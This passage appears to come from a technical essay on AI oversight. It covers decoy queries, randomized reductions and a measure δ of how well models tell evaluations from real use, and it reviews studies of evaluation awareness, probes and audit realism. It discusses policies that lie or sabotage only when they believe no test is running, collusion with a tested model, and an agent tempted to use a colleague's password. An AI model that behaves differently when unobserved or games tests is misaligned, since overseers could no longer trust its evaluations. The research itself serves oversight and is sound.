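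Mai and colleagues trained two models, BART-large and Qwen3.5-4B, to find the real prompt in a group. As the fakes became more realistic, the accuracy of both approached that of random guessing. The answers were also nearly as good as when the user sent the whole question openly. With GPT-4o on a set of questions called MuSiQue, 54% of the answers matched the correct one exactly, compared with 56% for the open question and 4% for a paraphraser that added noise for privacy. More fakes don't make the answers worse, because the real sub-prompts always reach the online model unchanged.

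Both attackers are small models by current standards, so a stronger one might do better. The number 45 also depends on the three details being unrelated. If the regulator hides Calder among 15 banks, its region among 15 regions and its loan book among 15 amounts, an observer who knows the industry can look for a bank, a region and an amount that belong together. The regulator could make the fakes in matching sets, one for each of 15 real banks, but then anyone who learns one real detail knows the others too.

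The larger problem for an overseer is that the real question stays readable. A company that sees questions about 15 banks doesn't know which one the user cares about, and that may be enough for the user's privacy. But a policy that tries to protect Calder can lie whenever a question mentions Calder and tell the truth about the other 14, without identifying the real question. The fake questions would work as decoys against a policy that tries to protect whichever bank the regulator is investigating, but only if she checked the replies to them. Mai and colleagues' users discard those replies unread.

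### Pieces made of numbers

Splitting works best when the pieces are calculations, since a random self-reduction can make each query say nothing about the input. Until recently, people had to find such reductions by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, built a program called Bitween that searches for them automatically:

1. It picks random values of x and r and evaluates the function f at points such as x, r, x + r, x − r and x·r.
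2. It multiplies the results together in various ways and uses regression to look for an equation that fits all the samples.
3. It rounds the coefficients to simple fractions.
4. It checks the equation with algebra software.

One of its discoveries concerns the *sigmoid*, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which neural networks use to squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1. From 15 samples, Bitween found that

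σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

Erata and colleagues believe this is the first known reduction for the sigmoid function. To find σ(1), A might choose r = 2, ask one oracle for σ(2) and another for σ(3), and receive 0.8808 and 0.9526. The formula then gives the correct value, 0.731, although neither oracle has seen the number 1.

Bitween was tested on 80 functions, including logarithms, trigonometric functions and several that neural networks use. With a fixed list of query points, it found reductions for 43 of them. When a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, could suggest other query points and test them with Bitween's tools, the total rose to 64. The additional functions included remainders after division and e to the power x². Inverse trigonometric functions were difficult for every method. A failed search doesn't prove that a function has no reduction, since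 Bitween tried only fairly simple equations.

A correct equation hides the input well only if the queries are also uniformly random. In their experiments, Erata and colleagues drew ordinary numbers between −10 and 10. If r comes from that range, an input of 9 produces values of x + r between −1 and 19, while −9 produces values between −19 and 1. These ranges barely overlap, so δ between the two inputs is 0.9, and the oracle can nearly always tell them apart.

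Drawing r from −1,000 to 1,000 would reduce δ to 0.009. But for values of r above about 50, an ordinary computer rounds both σ(r) and σ(x + r) to 1, and the formula becomes 0/0. Sine doesn't have this problem, because angles repeat every 360 degrees. A can pick a random angle r, ask for the sines of x + r and x − r, add them, and divide by twice the cosine of r, choosing another r if that cosine is too close to zero. Each oracle then receives an angle that is equally likely to have any value.

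The regulator could compute all of these functions without an AI, and "Will these borrowers repay?" has no known formula.

As with the bridge calculation, hiding the input leaves the function visible. Suppose the regulator wants a weighted total of four kinds of asset, with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. She can disguise the amounts, but an oracle that knows about banking may recognise the weights from bank capital rules and conclude that somebody is checking a bank. She can avoid this by treating the weights as inputs and disguising them too. Each product then multiplies two hidden numbers, so she needs three oracles, as in the earlier multiplication example. Each oracle learns only that somebody wants to multiply four pairs of numbers and add the results.

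## How well models and other observers pick out the real question

An overseer can estimate δ for questions in ordinary language by having observers try to tell targets from decoys, then working out from their success how large δ must be. Most experiments so far test something slightly different, such as whether a model can tell an evaluation from ordinary use, or whether a search engine can tell a person's real searches from fake ones.

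### From a score to a value of δ

Most studies of models report an AUROC, which here is the chance that an observer rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random ordinary conversation. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any observer

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + δ − δ²/2.

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)).

To see why, suppose an observer flags every conversation that scores above some cut-off. The share of evaluations it flags can exceed the share of ordinary conversations by at most δ, a limit that *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) also uses. The AUROC is the area under the curve you get by plotting the first share against the second for every cut-off. The curve can't rise more than δ above the diagonal or go higher than 1, so the area above it is at least that of a right triangle with legs of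 length 1 − δ.

| AUROC | δ is at least |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 |

An AUROC of 0.83 would be a problem for an overseer who relies on decoys. It is the best possible AUROC when 42% of targets contain a detail that never appears in a decoy, 42% of decoys contain a detail that never appears in a target, and the rest look the same. In that case, a policy could lie about 42% of targets without lying about any decoys. By the earlier bound for decoys in separate contexts, using more than three decoys wouldn't reduce this risk.

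The same AUROC could also come from a single clue that appears in 83% of targets and 17% of decoys. In that case δ is 0.66, but a policy that relies on the clue can't lie about most targets without also lying about some decoys. So it is more useful to know how many targets an observer can find while flagging almost no decoys, which the AUROC alone doesn't show.

Some studies report figures other than the AUROC. If an observer flags 90% of evaluations and 20% of ordinary conversations, δ is at least the difference, 0.7. If the observer sees one of each and has to pick out the evaluation, its accuracy can replace the AUROC in the formula, because an ideal observer's accuracy on such pairs equals its AUROC.

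### Evaluations and ordinary conversations

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 conversation transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best AUROC as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which an AI uses tools to carry out a task. For the agentic transcripts, δ must therefore be at least 0.68.

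Li and colleagues tested 12 models on a newer set of transcripts they collected, 413 from evaluations and 333 real ones. They wrote or borrowed 20 questions, such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best combination of up to five questions. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. An AUROC of 0.89 implies that δ is at least 0.53.

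A low score from one model doesn't make δ smaller, because δ depends on the transcripts and another observer may notice what that model missed. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google always scored higher than the same company's older models, so decoys that fool one model may not fool its successor.

Small changes in the question also affected the results. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never gave the "evaluation" answer when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind the interaction, but gave it more than 89% of the time when they asked where the same transcripts came from. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some AUROC scores by up to 0.08.

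Other researchers count how often a model raises the possibility of a test without being asked. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of some test runs. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer made such remarks less than 1% of the time, but possibly only because they had nowhere to write them.

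In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used both methods at OpenAI. GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts, and other copies of GPT-5.2 read them. One set of evaluations, which researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI published in 2025, tested for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of goals that the developer doesn't share.

| What the readers looked for | Evaluations | Real ChatGPT conversations |
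|---|---|---|
| Signs that the transcript was an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about how the model is overseen | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The first row covers all the evaluations, and the last two cover only the alignment tests. The first row implies that δ is at least 0.93. If a policy lied whenever this reader classified a conversation as real, it would lie in about 95% of real conversations and at most 1.1% of the tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the reader mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

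### Readings from inside the model

Researchers can look for the same distinction in a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes a prompt. They usually use a *linear probe*, which computes a score as a weighted sum of these numbers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds one from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same task in a similar style, but one sounds like it comes from a user who needs help and the other refers to a benchmark or test.

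A probe's score also gives a lower bound on δ, because activations can't contain clues missing from the prompt. The probe may score much higher than the model does when it answers in words, as Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues found when they tested 37 open models (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026).

They first asked the models to classify 500 of Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with the human score of 0.819 they cite from the original study. They then used prompts whose format didn't reveal their purpose. Some evaluation questions looked like casual chat, and some real requests looked like benchmark questions. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing.

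An overseer may need to do more than match the format of her decoys and targets. Nayan and colleagues also reworded prompts in a test of whether models know they are being overseen. The rewording reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, but their probes, trained on the original wording, still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. That implies a δ of at least 0.8 for prompts that the model seemed unable to tell apart.

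Probes can also mistake format for purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote real requests as benchmark questions, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. After training on pairs that separated format from purpose, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of these requests. It also correctly classified all the evaluation questions written in a casual style, so the models' activations contained some information about purpose as well as format.

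### Fake searches and decoy prompts

Web users tried decoy searches long before language models. TrackMeNot, an extension for the Firefox browser, keeps sending fake searches to hide the user's real ones. *TrackMeNot* (2011) distinguishes two levels of protection. A user can let the search engine learn that she is interested in bridges but hide which searches about bridges are hers. Or she can hide her interest in bridges, which takes many more fake searches.

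The search engine can look for clues in a single search or in the whole collection. *Your Interests According to Google* (2016) gives an example of each. A search can carry data showing that software generated it, and the collection can cover a wider range of topics than a normal person would search for. Real searches also tend to be related. Someone planning a trip to Lisbon might search for flights, hotels and tram tickets, while random searches lack such a connection. *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (2012) reports that grouping searches by meaning was enough to separate some of the real ones from those generated by TrackMeNot.

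*Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) tested four standard classifiers on 390 fake searches from TrackMeNot and 1,002 real ones from the AOL data. Their accuracy ranged from 72% to 84%. A classifier that called every search real would be right 72% of the time, so two of the four learned almost nothing useful. The best one must have caught at least 44% of the fakes, because it would need to catch that many to reach 84% even if it never misjudged a real search. If the result holds for new searches, δ is therefore at least 0.44.

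These classifiers judged one search at a time, but a search engine can study a user's history for months. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially as an observer collects more samples. In the deadline example, δ is 0.3 for one question. If an AI sees ten questions that are either all targets or all decoys, with independent deadlines, δ is 0.68. With 30 questions, it is about 0.91.

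Several recent systems send decoy prompts to language models or AI agents. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) considers an observer who sees only which websites a research agent visits and tries to guess the user's prompt. The defence runs decoy prompts on similar topics alongside the real one. A single decoy lowered the similarity between the guess and the real prompt by 0.10 on an automatic measure and by 0.23 when a language model judged it. Unlike this observer, an AI that answers the prompts sees them.

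*PromptPET* (2026) puts the real and false details in the same prompt. In one example, the model answers a question twice, once about a therapist and once about a dentist, and the user's software throws away the dentist answer. *SharedRequest* (2026) starts from a similar idea but uses a separate prompt for each false version, then looks for ways to reduce the overhead, which grows with the number of versions. Like ConfusionPrompt, both leave the real question readable and don't check the decoys' answers, so they wouldn't catch a policy of answering falsely whenever the word "therapist" appears.

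### Recognising a test is not the same as lying

To pass bad bridges, a policy mainly needs to tell whether a false answer would help, which it would in some tests but not in most real conversations. One of Li and colleagues' 20 questions, whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to hurt anyone in the real world, comes closer to what an overseer wants to measure. But their AUROC scores combine answers to several questions, so they don't show how well models answer this one.

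A model that recognises an evaluation also doesn't necessarily behave differently. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of recognition and behaviour across their models, and only one of the 15 pairs of measures was clearly related. The models that were best at recognising evaluations changed their behaviour least when the framing of a harmful request changed.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%. The results don't show whether the models had no inclination to sabotage anything or held back because they suspected a test.

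It is also unclear how well a model's answer to a direct question reflects what its policy uses, because the question may prompt the model to look for clues it would otherwise ignore. In OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-5.2 identified almost every transcript as an evaluation when asked, but explicitly reasoned about being in one at most 26.8% of the time. Li and colleagues use AUROC partly because it doesn't change if asking raises the scores of evaluations and real conversations equally, but asking might not raise them equally.

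Asking a model directly could also understate how well it recognizes the real question. The model might not answer honestly, and Li and colleagues say nobody has tested the assumption that it does. It might also be unable to report information that a probe can find in its activations.

A classifier gives only a lower bound on δ for the material the researchers used. A better classifier could raise that bound, and different material could change δ itself. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, models judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than conversations written by other models. Models that appear to recognize tests may therefore be partly recognizing a writing style.

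### Making decoys more realistic

If decoys are easy to recognize, an overseer can take them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had GPT-5.2 write a new reply. On all three measures in the table above, the rates for these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. Conventional evaluations had shown differences of up to a thousandfold. The result is encouraging, but similar rates on three measures don't prove that δ is small, because the two kinds of conversation could differ in ways that these readers overlooked.

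Tool results are harder to imitate because they depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the results of tool calls in coding sessions, then asked a version of GPT-5.4 to pick the real session from each pair. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time, which implies a δ of at least 0.52. They then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past tool results, and read access to live services. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

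An overseer without access to such data can try to make invented scenarios more realistic. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, has an auditor model play the user and make up tool results for the model under test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) modifies Petri so that the auditor prepares four versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticises each version twice, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the most realistic one. The tested model then compared whole audits with real conversations. The table shows how often it ranked the audit as more realistic and the resulting lower bound on δ.

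| Tested model | Ordinary audit | Improved audit | Lower bound on δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.55 → 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.86 → 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.47 → 0.32 |

Even after the changes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could tell most audits from real conversations. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 had hardly ever mentioned being tested, but when asked, it ranked 99% of them as less realistic than real conversations. A fall in the lower bound doesn't prove that δ fell by the same amount, because the revisions targeted clues that the tested model could point out.

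Making the audits more realistic also made them less faithful to what they were supposed to test. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The method also poses a problem for an overseer who distrusts the model, because a copy of that model helps write the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion but didn't investigate it.

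They also tried running the tested model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools matched those in actual use. In coding audits, this raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8. They then began audits with the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, to see how much of the remaining difference came from the subject matter. In those audits, neither improvement alone brought the rate to 20% for either model, so δ was still at least 0.37 with the task held fixed.

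In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had an auditor take over partway through real coding sessions. In one scenario, the AI had to upload some code, its own password failed, and a colleague's password was in a nearby file. A separate model compared these continued sessions with other real sessions and judged the continued ones more realistic 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits the auditor had made up entirely. A tested model expressed suspicion of a test five times in 900 continued sessions.

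This comparison used only ten original sessions, and each continued session shared its opening with one of them. Nearly all the variation in the realism scores came from which session the auditor had continued, so the judge may have been rating mainly the shared opening, which was real in both. But a policy that waits for a chance to use someone else's password would look at the part the auditor added.

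### Important questions are rare and look important

Real conversations make good decoys for ordinary questions, but the question an overseer cares about is rarely ordinary. Souly and colleagues showed this by separating clues in the environment, such as implausible tool results, from clues in the task. When they recreated ordinary coding tasks in a more realistic version of Petri, the models they tested could hardly tell the recreations from the institute's own coding sessions. The best one, the early version of Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 62% of the time, which implies a δ of at least 0.13. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, often explaining that these were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the ordinary sessions.

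Souly and colleagues point out that a model's suspicion that it is being tested needn't spoil the test. If the model would also suspect a test when given a real task of the same kind, its behaviour in the test may still be a good guide to its behaviour in the real task. Similarly, an engineer's decoys don't have to look like everyday conversations, as long as they look like real questions about bridges that are about to open.

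She may have trouble finding enough of them. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a decision as serious as hers, a million conversations would contain about ten. To repeat the earlier check with 300 decoys, she would have to search about 30 million. She would also need to know the right answers, which ordinary chat records seldom contain. Williams and colleagues note a similar limit on their own method, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

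She could use old permit applications, which were serious when engineers submitted them and whose outcomes she now knows. But their number is limited, the AI may have read about some of those bridges in training, and none of them uses the new steel. She could also invent applications, but invented high-stakes scenarios are the ones that models have recognised most easily.
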